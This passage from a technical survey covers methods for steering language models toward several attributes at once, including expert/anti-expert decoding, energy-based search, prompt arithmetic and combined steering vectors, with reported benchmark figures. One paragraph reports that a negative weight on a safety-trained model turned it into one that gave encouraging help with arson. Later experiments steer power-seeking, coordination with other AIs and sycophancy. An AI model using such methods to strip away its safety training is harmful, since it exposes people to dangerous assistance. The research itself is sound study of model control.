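| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With weights of 1, the product for A is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. B gets 0.09 and C gets 0.018, and dividing each by their sum, 0.188, gives the fifth column. B has the highest probability because it scores moderately on both attributes, while A and C each score poorly on one. B's probability rises to 79% with weights of 3 and to more than 99% with weights of 10. The model's output loses variety because it almost always picks the same token when it reaches this point.

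No token here is both clearly positive and clearly formal, but the resulting probabilities can't show that. Without token B, token A would get 93% of the probability at weights of 3, even though its positivity score is only 0.2. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between tokens' scores.

A real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens usually contains some token that scores well on both attributes but makes no sense in the sentence. If a fourth token had a base probability of one in ten thousand and scored 0.9 on both attributes, it would get less than 1% of the probability at weights of 3, but 87% at weights of 10.

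*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this failure attribute collapse, in which fluency drops rapidly beyond some critical control strength. In the paper's example, the text so far is "The painting", and two helper models represent positive and negative writing. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative model gives it 0.01, so its positivity score is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, and the score is 0.38. Raising the scores to the power of 10 multiplies the odds of "good" over "of" by about 7,000, and the model may well write "The painting good".

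Their remedy replaces each helper probability p with −1/ln p before computing the score. This keeps the tokens in the same order but brings the two scores to 0.67 and 0.46, so the same exponent multiplies the odds by only about 40. In their tests, perplexity stayed fairly stable as the strength rose. At high strength, about 10% of the 200 most likely tokens after combination were also in the top 200 of both the original model and the attribute factor, compared with about 1% without the remedy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why the remedy works.

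### Expert and anti-expert models

A classifier has to judge every candidate token, which is slow, and it needs training on unfinished texts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, use a pair of language models instead. To reduce toxicity, they fine-tuned an "expert" copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" copy on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had. The method, DExperts, then generates each token in four steps:

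1. The base model computes its logits z, and the program discards all but the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.
2. The expert and the anti-expert process the same text and compute their own logits, z⁺ and z⁻.
3. The program adds the scaled difference: z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻).
4. It applies softmax to z′ and samples a token.

In terms of probabilities, step 3 multiplies each base probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. If the pair modelled non-toxic and toxic text perfectly, p⁺/p⁻ would be proportional to the odds that the text is non-toxic, so DExperts is the product formula with odds in place of probabilities. Step 1 removes the one-in-ten-thousand token before step 3 can raise its probability.

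On 10,000 harmless prompts, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of the prompts. DExperts reduced this to 12.8% at α = 2, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Human raters found the two models' outputs equally fluent. Steering towards positive sentiment at α = 3.2 increased perplexity more, from 29.3 to 45.8, and raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%. For prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, only 36% of continuations became positive.

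The subtraction is important for fluency. Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment pair on film reviews, and text from the positive expert alone tended to drift towards films, with a perplexity of 64.3. The anti-expert has a similar bias, so most of it cancels in z⁺ − z⁻. Using the toxic anti-expert without a matching expert raised perplexity from 32.4 to 52.0.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the sentiment task on GPT-2 Medium, where DExperts reached 94.7% accuracy at a perplexity of 52.0. Their own method reached 96.8% at a perplexity of 26.7, but its wording was somewhat less varied, which they attribute to the high control strength.

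To control several attributes, one could add a difference for each:

z′ = z + α₁(z₁⁺ − z₁⁻) + α₂(z₂⁺ − z₂⁻) + …

Liu and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but did not test it.

### Scoring whole texts

Forecasts about unfinished text are unnecessary if the program always works with a complete one. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, give every complete text X an energy, a number that is lower for better texts:

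E(X) = α₁E₁(X) + α₂E₂(X) + …, with p(X) ∝ e^(−E(X))

If an energy is the negative logarithm of a probability, this is again a product of experts with exponents. But an energy can be any score, such as a count of words from a list. In the experiments, one term measured fluency using BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the context on both sides. Another was −log p(a | X) from an ordinary classifier. For rewriting tasks, an additional term counted the words that differed from the original.

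Nobody can calculate e^(−E) for every possible text, so the method searches by small changes. It starts from a draft or a row of blanks, hides one token at random and has BERT propose a replacement. It then computes the energy of the new text and accepts the change with probability

min(1, e^(E_old − E_new) · q)

where q corrects for BERT proposing some words more readily than others. With q = 1, the program always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by 1 about 37% of the time. Each position gets between 8 and 15 such attempts.

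For 20-token texts with a set sentiment, the classifier used in the energy function classified 96% of the outputs as correct, but an independent classifier did so for only 66%. The search had evidently found some texts that scored well only because of quirks in the first classifier. Other methods that optimise a classifier's score run the same risk, so a score from the classifier used for steering is weak evidence that a text has the intended attribute.

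One experiment shows a drawback of adding a term. The task was to rewrite sentences so that their characters seemed more or less active, for example by changing "needed new shoes" to "got new shoes". Two terms measured this property, a classifier and a count of verbs from a word list, and the energy included one or both.

| Attribute terms in the energy | Correct by the classifier | Correct by the word list | Median perplexity | Words changed |
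|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original sentences) | 7% | 10% | 154 | 0 |
| Classifier | 97% | 69% | 211 | 1.4 |
| Word list | 23% | 86% | 232 | 1.6 |
| Both | 90% | 89% | 262 | 2.5 |

Satisfying both attributes took more changes and left the sentences less fluent than satisfying either one alone. Two attributes that actually conflict would presumably require even more changes and reduce fluency further.

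Ding and colleagues tested such a case, combining two sentiments with four news topics. They compared DExperts and Mix and Match with their own method, MacLaSa, which also adds up classifier energies, but over compressed representations of texts. MacLaSa trains an autoencoder to turn each text into 128 numbers and back, with a penalty that keeps the representations of film reviews and news articles close together. It then searches for 128 numbers with low total energy and decodes them into text.

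| Method | Both attributes correct | Perplexity | Human score for attributes (1–5) | Human score for fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 24% | 38.7 | 1.98 | 2.38 |
| Mix and Match | 50% | 68.7 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| MacLaSa | 59% | 28.2 | 3.54 | 3.25 |

Choosing among the eight combinations at random would give 12.5%, and DExperts did not do much better, despite its success with sentiment alone. However, its pairing of an expert with an anti-expert suits a two-way choice better than a choice among four topics. Mix and Match came second according to the classifiers but last according to human raters, who were told to ignore fluency when scoring the attributes. There were only four raters, and their agreement was no more than fair. Still, Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same gap between a classifier's scores and an independent assessment. MacLaSa did best on every measure in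 the table, but it lacks the main convenience of the other two methods because adding an attribute means retraining the whole autoencoder.

### Formulas over prompted models

A prompt can replace a trained expert for any attribute the model can already imitate. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) run the same chat model with different system prompts and treat each run as a separate distribution. For example, 2M_formal − M doubles the log-probabilities under a formal prompt and subtracts those under no special prompt. The resulting text is more formal than text generated with the formal prompt alone.

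In general, for distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on,

log P = (λ₁ log Q₁ + λ₂ log Q₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) + constant

They prove that this P minimises the weighted sum of its KL divergences from all the Qs, so the weights have a meaning that exponents in Bayes' rule lack. Dividing by the total weight makes the formula an average. If three prompts have equal weights, each contributes a third, and adding a fourth with the same weight reduces each contribution to a quarter. Adding an attribute therefore weakens the existing ones, whereas in DExperts each new pair adds to the total adjustment.

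Averaging logarithms has the same weakness as multiplying probabilities, since one very low value can make a token unlikely even when the other is high. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under one prompt and 0.0001 under another, equal weights give it about 0.007 before rescaling. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a union operator, which takes the larger of the two probabilities, here 0.5, and so favours tokens that suit either prompt rather than only those that suit both. When they asked for an answer by someone both human and alien, averaging produced a mostly human-sounding answer, while the union mixed the two.

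The union can also limit a control to the relevant tokens. The formula for reducing toxicity is M − 0.96 · union(M_toxic, M), where M_toxic is the same model conditioned on toxicity. If a token is no more likely under M_toxic than under M, its probability changes only through rescaling. If it is more likely under M_toxic, the formula sharply reduces its probability. For example, a token that is 1.1 times as likely under M_toxic as under M falls to about a tenth of its original probability.

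The test used replies to 2,000 toxic forum messages. In Pythia 12B, plain subtraction (M − 0.6M_toxic) lowered the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union formula lowered toxicity further, to 0.170, and left perplexity at 22.9. Adding a toxicity classifier with a small weight lowered toxicity to 0.148, with perplexity at 23.9. The union formula's advantage over plain subtraction was smaller when GPT-4 compared their replies. GPT-4 preferred the union in 41% of cases and subtraction in 33%, and for Llama 2 13B the split was 40% to 38%.

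To control several attributes at once, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote two long formulas for a chat model. One combined happiness, simplicity and sport, and the other combined formality, educational content and simplicity. They varied one weight at a time over 1,000 tasks, and most attributes rose roughly linearly with their share of the total weight. The highest perplexity was 6.2, against 4.8 for the worst single prompt, an increase of nearly 30% that they describe as slight.

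### Models trained on different rewards

Benchmark results are available for a related method, multi-objective decoding, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply to models that have each had their own fine-tuning. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward R, with a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best possible model under this objective is

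πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(Rᵢ(y)/β)

for a response y and reward Rᵢ. Now raise each trained model to a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, and multiply:

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · … ∝ π₀(y) · e^((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …)/β)

Training on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced exactly this model. The derivation does not require the two attributes to be independent, because the target is a weighted reward rather than their joint probability.

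The guarantee assumes perfectly trained models and complete responses. If each model's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal, Shi and colleagues prove that the combination falls short of the best achievable value by at most 2e^C · L, where C limits how far training moved the models from π₀. That is about 5L for C = 1 and 40L for C = 3, so the guarantee weakens quickly for heavily trained models. The program also picks one token at a time, applying the weighted product to unfinished text, and they warn that this may reduce quality.

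One experiment combined three models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-weight model for coding and two 13-billion-weight models, one for safety and one for general quality. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Toxigen measures toxic output.

| Weights (coding, safety, quality) | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | Toxigen (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
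| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With equal weights, the combination was better at reasoning than any of the three models and worse at coding than any of them. A combination can therefore score outside the range of the models in it. One possible reason is that code has to be exact, so a token that is a compromise between three models can break a program, whereas a reasoning answer can survive a change of wording. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, coding exceeded its original level. Shi and colleagues report that this setting improved on the coding model by 7.9% to 33.3% on three of the tests, but on GSM8K it scored below both of the other models.

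In a separate test with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved 12.8% more total reward than averaging the models' weights. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness with humour better than the method did.

A weight can also be negative, so a safety-trained model can be used to produce harmful text. With a weight of 5 on the helpful model and −4 on the harmless one, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model gave a fluent, encouraging answer to a question about arson.

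*One Model for All* (2026), which covers language models with several adjustable objectives, cites *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* by Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025).

### The cost of running extra models

All these methods add computation for every token or text. DExperts needs two extra models per attribute, so controlling two attributes would mean running five models. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation alone and 0.334 seconds when a pair of models of the same size controlled one attribute. A pair with about a sixth as many weights took 0.186 seconds and reduced toxicity slightly more, but perplexity was 38.2 instead of 32.4.

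Mix and Match is much slower because it revises a text many times. It took Mireshghallah and colleagues 8 seconds to generate 20 tokens with it. In their two-attribute tests, Ding and colleagues measured 165 seconds per sentence for Mix and Match, 0.64 for DExperts and 0.10 for MacLaSa.

Shi and colleagues' method keeps every model in memory, a total of about 33 billion weights for the three Tülu models. Low-rank adapters on a shared model reduce this number. Prompting a single model in different ways requires only one set of weights, but each prompt still needs its own run. Dekoninck and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 13B Chat with one prompt and 97 with four. Speculative sampling cut the four-prompt time to between 43 and 46 milliseconds without changing the final probabilities. In this method, part of the formula drafts several tokens and the remaining terms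 check them together in one pass. It cannot be used for classifier terms, and it saves less time as the control gets stronger because the full formula rejects more of the drafted tokens.

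## Adding several steering vectors together

Reweighting token probabilities takes an extra run of a model for almost every attribute. Steering vectors are cheaper to combine, since a single run can carry several of them at the cost of a few additions per token. The simplest combination multiplies each vector by its own strength and adds all of them at one layer:

h′ = h + Σ αₖvₖ, summed over the n attributes

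Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues used this sum as a baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026). They added every vector at layer 10 with a strength of 3.0, which they chose by testing one behaviour at a time. The order of the vectors does not affect the result.

Ideally, an operator would tune each vector's strength once, on its own, and reuse that setting in any combination. But long vectors dominate the sum, and vectors that are not at right angles strengthen or weaken each other. Researchers have tried several variants of the sum to fix this.

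### Variants of the sum

| Variant | What the control adds | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ αₖvₖ | Each vector's strength | Total length, which usually grows with n |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ αₖvₖ | The direction of the sum | Each vector's share, which shrinks as 1/n |
| Mean of unit vectors | (α/n) Σ vₖ/\|vₖ\| | Equal weight for every attribute | Total length, which depends on the angles |
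| Orthogonalised | α₁v₁ + α₂v₂⊥ | The first vector | The second vector, which loses its overlap with the first |
| One vector per layer | αₖvₖ at layer lₖ | Each vector's strength and layer | The activations that later vectors meet |

If four steering vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, their sum is twice as long as a single vector, and their mean is half as long as a single vector. Adding the sum gives each attribute its full strength but disturbs the residual stream more. Adding the mean disturbs it less but gives each attribute only a quarter of its strength.

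Scaling every vector to length 1 stops long vectors from dominating. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that the longest of several trait vectors in Llama 3.2 3B was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. But the scaling also discards the separately tuned strengths, so an attribute that needs a strong push gets the same weight as one that needs a weak push. Only the shared α remains to be set, and Subbiah and colleagues set it to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. The combined vector's length still depends on the angles between the vectors. For two vectors with cosine similarity c, it is α√((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71α at right angles and 0.52α when c = −0.45.

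Orthogonalising removes from the second vector whatever it shares with the first:

v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂·v̂₁)v̂₁, where v̂₁ = v₁/|v₁|

The last variant gives each vector its own layer, usually the one where it worked best alone. If two vectors have the same best layer, some researchers add the two together or give one of them its next-best layer. Subbiah and colleagues instead moved the second vector to a neighbouring layer. They also used separate layers whenever two vectors had different best layers, even when testing the tuned mean or orthogonalisation, so for some pairs those two variants gave the same results as the separate-layer variant.

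Vectors added at different layers still combine in the residual stream. A vector added at layer 11 is still present when another is added at layer 15. After the last addition, the stream contains the sum of all the vectors, along with whatever the blocks in between computed in response. Unlike in a single-layer sum, some blocks process the first vector before the second is added.

### The push on each attribute

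When several vectors share a layer, the movement along any one of them depends on all the others. Call the movement along vᵢ the push on attribute i. It is the dot product of vᵢ with the whole addition, which is their cosine similarity before dividing by the lengths:

pushᵢ = vᵢ · Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ αⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

If every vector has length 1, then vᵢ·vᵢ is 1 and every other vᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Attribute i therefore receives its own strength, plus the strength of each other vector multiplied by the cosine of that vector's angle with vᵢ.

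Suppose the health service wants answers that are concise but written for experts. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for these two attributes at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both vectors at a strength of 1 pushes each attribute by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, a little over half the push it would get alone.

The operator can restore the missing push by raising the strengths, but this makes the total addition longer. The smallest addition that gives every attribute a push of 1 follows from the table of cosines, G, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ·vⱼ. Any part of the addition at right angles to all the vectors would increase its length without pushing any attribute, so the smallest addition must be a weighted sum of the vectors. Its pushes are Gα, where α now stands for the list of strengths. Setting them all to 1 gives α = G⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones.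 The squared length of the addition is then

αᵀGα = 1ᵀG⁻¹1

For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, a shift of 1 along each vector requires both strengths to be 1/(1 + c), and the squared length of the combined vector is 2/(1 + c). When c = −0.45, the strengths are 1.82 and the squared length is 3.64, compared with 2 for vectors at right angles. If capability loss grows with the square of the added length, as Wolf and colleagues argue, steering with this pair would reduce capability 1.8 times as much as steering with an orthogonal pair, for the same shift along each vector.

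A positive cosine has the opposite effect. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for "casual" and "empathetic", so the plain sum pushes each attribute by 1.46. Strengths of 0.68 would be enough to push each by about 1, and the combined vector would have a squared length of 1.37. An operator who reuses the single-vector strengths would push both attributes too hard.

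More attributes can make the problem much worse. If three vectors all had a cosine of −0.45 with each other, a push of 1 on each attribute would require a strength of 10 for each vector, and their weighted sum would have a squared length of 30. At −0.5, no strengths would achieve this, because the three vectors would lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, and cancel when added equally.

Orthogonalising the second vector fully restores only the first vector's push. With "concise" first, v₂⊥ has no component along the "concise" vector, so "concise" gets its full push of 1. But the "concise" vector still pushes "expert" by −0.45. If the operator rescales v₂⊥ to length 1, it adds √(1 − c²) = 0.89 to the "expert" push, for a total of 0.44. Reversing the order swaps the two totals, so the operator has to decide which attribute matters more.

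| Addition, for c = −0.45 | Push on "concise" | Push on "expert" | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with strengths of 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Orthogonalised, second vector rescaled | 1 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Orthogonalised, second vector not rescaled | 1 | 0.35 | 1.80 |
| Sum with strengths of 1.82 | 1 | 1 | 3.64 |

These geometric figures do not predict behaviour. A push of 1 moves the activation by a known amount, but its effect on the text depends on the later layers. The negative cosine may also reflect a conflict between expertise and brevity, since expert answers tend to contain more detail, and no choice of strengths can fit all of it into two sentences.

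Steering vectors for strongly related attributes can have effects on behaviour that don't simply add up. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and found a cosine of 0.87 between power-seeking and coordination with other AIs. Two random directions in that model's residual stream would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. They varied the strength of the coordination vector from −1 to 1 and measured how far the model's preference for coordinating answers moved, as a difference in logits. It moved by 1.80 when they also added a fixed amount of the power-seeking vector, and by 0.60 when they subtracted it. If the two vectors' effects simply added, the preference would have moved by the same amount in both cases.

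Ogasawara and colleagues also show that order matters for controls that set a position instead of adding a fixed amount. Such a control moves the activation h along a unit vector u until u·h reaches a target. If a second control then does the same along a related vector, it partly undoes the first. They tested ten combinations with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, and calculated the standard deviation of one attribute's score as they changed the other's strength. The average was 0.98 for the attribute they set first and 0.36 for the one they set last, compared with 1.51 under plain addition. Solving for both positions together removed the effect of order and gave an average of 0.83, which is worse than the result for the attribute set last.

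### The first systematic test

van der Weij and colleagues were the first to test several of these variants systematically. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking and political sycophancy. Each behaviour had about 1,000 two-choice questions. They made a CAA vector from 500 of them, used 200 to choose settings and kept the rest for testing. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

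They first steered each behaviour alone, trying 14 strengths at each of eight layers, in both directions. Layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four of the vectors could raise and lower their behaviours, though by different amounts. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect there.

They then combined all five vectors into one in eight ways. They gave each vector either its tuned strength or a strength of 1, took either the sum or the mean, and either added or subtracted the result. Most of the combinations failed. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction, but subtracting the tuned sum raised it above its unsteered level. No combination had much effect on wealth seeking. Opposition to immigration generally fell when they added the combined vector and rose when they subtracted it, the reverse of what they intended. Some combinations made the model give nearly the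 same answer to every question.

van der Weij and colleagues had predicted smaller effects, on the grounds that mixing directions would weaken each one. But some of the failures may simply be due to the doses. The mean of five vectors at a strength of 1 gives each a strength of 0.2, and myopia had needed 2 at layer 15, ten times as much. When they subtracted the tuned sum at that layer, the sycophancy vector had a strength of 5 and the others had between 0.5 and 2. Unless it was much shorter than the rest, the largest part of the sum came from a vector that had done almost nothing alone.

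In their last experiment, they added each vector at a different layer: myopia at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. They used the same strength for all five and varied it from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Myopia and wealth seeking now responded about as well as they had when steered alone. Opposition to immigration responded only at low strengths, agreeableness moved the wrong way at low strengths, and sycophancy again did not respond. At high strengths, the model increasingly gave the same answer to every question.

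They measured the loss of capability by having the steered model predict 500,000 tokens of ordinary text and code, and counting how often its most likely token was correct. At strengths of −1 and 1, accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. Like a multiple-choice benchmark, this test can miss damage that would show in longer answers.

They concluded that separate layers are more promising than a combined vector, probably because each vector disturbs the others less. But the comparison was uneven, because they tested the separate-layer method at 81 strengths and each combined vector at only one. Myopia and wealth seeking, the two behaviours that worked, also had the earliest layers and were the only two with questions written by people, and the order never changed. Any of these could explain why those two behaviours did better than agreeableness.

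The model also had to answer only with a letter or a "yes" or "no", so these results may not carry over to written answers. Van der Weij and colleagues tested just one model, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They suggest that setting each vector's strength separately would probably improve the results.

### Later tests of separate layers

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, cite this result as their reason for adding vectors at separate layers instead of merging them. They steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, towards two instructions at once, with each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. One test combined a format, such as quotation marks around the whole answer, with a length limit, and another combined lower-case text with avoiding a given word. Adherence to both instructions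 improved in each test. A program can check these attributes exactly, so the result does not depend on a judge. However, these instructions hardly conflict with each other, and Stolfo and colleagues expect problems with instructions that do.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, extended the approach to four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion weights. They steered the answer's language, its conciseness and the model's refusals, reusing the strengths that had worked for single vectors. Steering language and one other attribute generally produced both, though less reliably when the other was conciseness. Steering all three worked much better for some languages than for others. In the three-way test, the conciseness and refusal vectors shared a layer (layer 14 of 32 in the smallest model), so they were added there and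 only language had its own layer. The successful results are therefore also evidence for plain addition.

The three kinds of vector were nearly at right angles to one another, and Kang and colleagues suggest that combining them may require this. They note that language and conciseness, the pair that combined less reliably, had a slightly positive cosine. But that overlap appeared only in late layers, whereas they applied the vectors in early and middle layers. With so few pairs, the link between angle and reliability is still a guess.

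In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) directly compared applying the vectors at separate layers with applying their mean, using written answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B towards a group of four traits (including power-seeking) and a group of three (including sycophancy). They made each vector in two ways, by averaging and by training, which gave 28 comparisons. A judge scored each trait from 1 to 5, and they measured the slope of this score as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5.

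Separate layers had a higher slope than the mean in 17 of the 28 comparisons, 11 of 14 in Llama but 6 of 14 in Mistral. For power-seeking in Llama with averaged vectors, the slope was 0.216 with separate layers and 0.026 with the mean. For hallucination in Mistral with trained vectors, separate layers reversed the effect, giving a slope of −0.462 compared with 0.515 for the mean.

The doses were unequal here too. At the same α, the separate-layer method applied each of the four vectors at full strength, while the mean applied each at a quarter of its strength. If the effect were proportional to the dose, that alone would reduce a slope of 0.216 to about 0.05. The mean's slope was even lower, so dose may account for much, but probably not all, of the difference.

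The poor results in Mistral may have come from the choice of layers. Wicaksana and colleagues picked the layers where a test best separated examples with and without each trait. For Mistral, these were often layers 0 to 2, much earlier than the layers where single vectors usually steer well. In the one group of Mistral tests where all the vectors were added at middle layers (10, 11 and 13), using separate layers beat using the mean on all three traits. But in Llama, vectors at layers 0, 4 and 5 also beat the mean, which complicates this explanation.

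The comparison also leaves out coherence, which has been the main problem with steering at separate layers. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B on the Big Five personality traits, with a separately trained vector for each trait at its own layer. The text became incoherent before the traits had changed much. Subbiah and colleagues also found that vectors at separate layers gave less coherent text than a mean of unit vectors.

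Hoppe and colleagues explain the failure with a formula. If hₖ is the stream just after the control adds vector k at layer lₖ, and F stands for the layers between one addition and the next, then

hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁) + αₖvₖ

Each vₖ came from activations of the unsteered model, but F(hₖ₋₁) already contains the effects of every earlier vector. The direction that separated extraverted from introverted text in ordinary activations may no longer do so in the shifted ones. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected the same problem but judged it minor in their tests. Steering strength could explain the disagreement, since later activations stay close to normal only if the shift is small. The total amount added may also matter, because steering at separate layers applies every vector at full strength and the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

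To solve the problem, Hoppe and colleagues train each later vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. In their tests, this changed the model's personality more for the same rise in perplexity. But the method is less convenient than simple addition, because each new vector needs training and depends on the ones before it.

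## How controls interfere with one another

Suppose the health service switches on its caution and concision vectors together and gets answers that are neither cautious nor concise. Such interference can have several causes, and adjusting the control strengths fixes only some of them. The two attributes may be impossible to combine in one text. The vectors may point partly against each other, or one may have so large an effect that it masks the other's. Later layers may work poorly on activations that the first control has already shifted. Even if both attributes appear as intended, the controls may have changed something that nobody was measuring, such as how often the model refuses.

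### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting demands | Switch the vectors off, ask for both attributes in the prompt, and score many drafts | Even the best draft scores low on one attribute |
| Overlapping or opposed directions | Steer one attribute alone and score the other, then remove the part that the two vectors share and repeat | The other score moves at first, and much less after the removal |
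| One vector drowning out another | Rescale the vectors so that each has the same effect when used alone | The weaker attribute comes back |
| Later layers in an unfamiliar state | Remake the second vector from activations recorded while the first control is on | The new vector works better than the old one at the same length |
| Untargeted change | Score attributes that nobody asked to change, with and without the control | One of them moves |

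The prompt test can mislead because a model may fail it through poor writing, so it helps to have a person try before concluding that no such text exists. When a control changes an attribute it doesn't target, the cause may be overlap between its vector and that attribute's direction, or a link between the two attributes in ordinary writing. A second test, removing the shared part of the vector, helps to tell these causes apart.

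A first test for interference needs only four runs, with no control, each control alone, and both together. Suppose a judge scores caution at 40 without steering, 70 with the caution vector, 34 with the concision vector and 50 with both. If the two effects added up, the score with both would be 40 + 30 − 6 = 64. The concision vector lowers the score by 6 points on its own, perhaps because the directions overlap or because short answers have less room for warnings. The other 14 points are lost only when both controls are on, which suggests that the controls make conflicting demands, that one drowns out the other, or that together they put the model in an unfamiliar state.

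For weak controls with strengths α and β, the change in the caution score is roughly

aα + bβ + cαβ

where a is the effect of the caution vector, b is the effect of the concision vector on caution, and c measures how much each control alters the other's effect. Halving both strengths halves bβ but divides cαβ by four, so an operator can reduce the second problem faster by steering more gently. The coordination and power-seeking vectors that Ogasawara and colleagues combined must have had a large c, since their effects did not simply add up.

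One vector can drown out another of equal length, because some attributes respond more strongly than others. *Steering Without Breaking* turned up features from sparse autoencoders to control sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. The topic features separated sport from business two to three times as sharply as the sentiment features separated positive from negative, so equal strengths pushed topic too hard and sentiment too little.

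To balance the attributes, the researchers found the lowest strength at which each one reached a set level when controlled alone, then kept those strengths in proportion. If topic needs a strength of 4 and sentiment needs 10, topic always gets 40% of sentiment's strength. With strength otherwise constant over the steps, this raised classifiers' average confidence that the text had the intended attributes by 6.4, 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points in three models. It lowered that confidence by 6.7 points in the fourth, so unequal effects were evidently not the only problem.

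### Three difficult pairs

The tests give different results for the pairs formal and casual, concise and expert, and honest and kind. The discussion below is reasoning, except for one measured cosine.

Formal and casual fail the prompt test in any single sentence because they are opposite ends of one scale. Two vectors made from the same examples with the labels swapped have a cosine of exactly −1, and adding them at equal strength leaves the model unsteered. If each vector instead comes from comparing its style with plain text, the two may not cancel completely, but what remains need not make the text formal or casual. A letter can still have a formal body and a casual postscript, but to produce one by steering, the strengths would have to change partway through the text, which a fixed sum does not allow.

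An answer can be both concise and expert, depending on what the judge means by expert. "Ibuprofen can blunt antihypertensives and impair renal function; monitor both" is short and uses a doctor's vocabulary, so a judge who looks for specialist terms would call it expert, but one who looks for thoroughness would not. The cosine of −0.45 that Ghasemi and colleagues measured between the concise and expert vectors might therefore come from the examples, if the expert answers were longer than the others. An engineer could check this by rebuilding the expert vector from pairs of answers matched for length. If the cosine moved towards zero, length was the main reason the vectors were opposed, and the new expert vector should combine better with the concise one.

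Honesty and kindness conflict only on some prompts. They do not conflict when a user asks for a bus timetable, but they can when a user shares a weak short story. The prompt test should therefore cover welcome and unwelcome truths separately. A tactful reply can usually be both honest and kind, for example by saying that the dialogue works but the opening is too slow. The vectors might still conflict if the kind examples are mostly praise, because the kindness vector would then partly encode flattery. Anyone combining the two vectors should also measure sycophancy, even though neither targets it.

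### Whether geometry predicts interference

If the cosine between two vectors predicted whether they would interfere, engineers could avoid a lot of testing. Raj tested part of this idea by steering towards one behaviour and measuring another. Seven behaviours give 42 ordered pairs, since steering sycophancy and measuring refusal is a different experiment from the reverse. Raj tested every pair at seven depths, from 25% to 75% of the way through each of four models, giving 1,176 measurements. Every added vector had a relative strength η of 0.2, so differences in length could not affect the comparison.

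For each pair, Raj compared the cosine with the transfer:

transfer from i to j = (average probability of the answer matching j while steering i) − (the same without steering)

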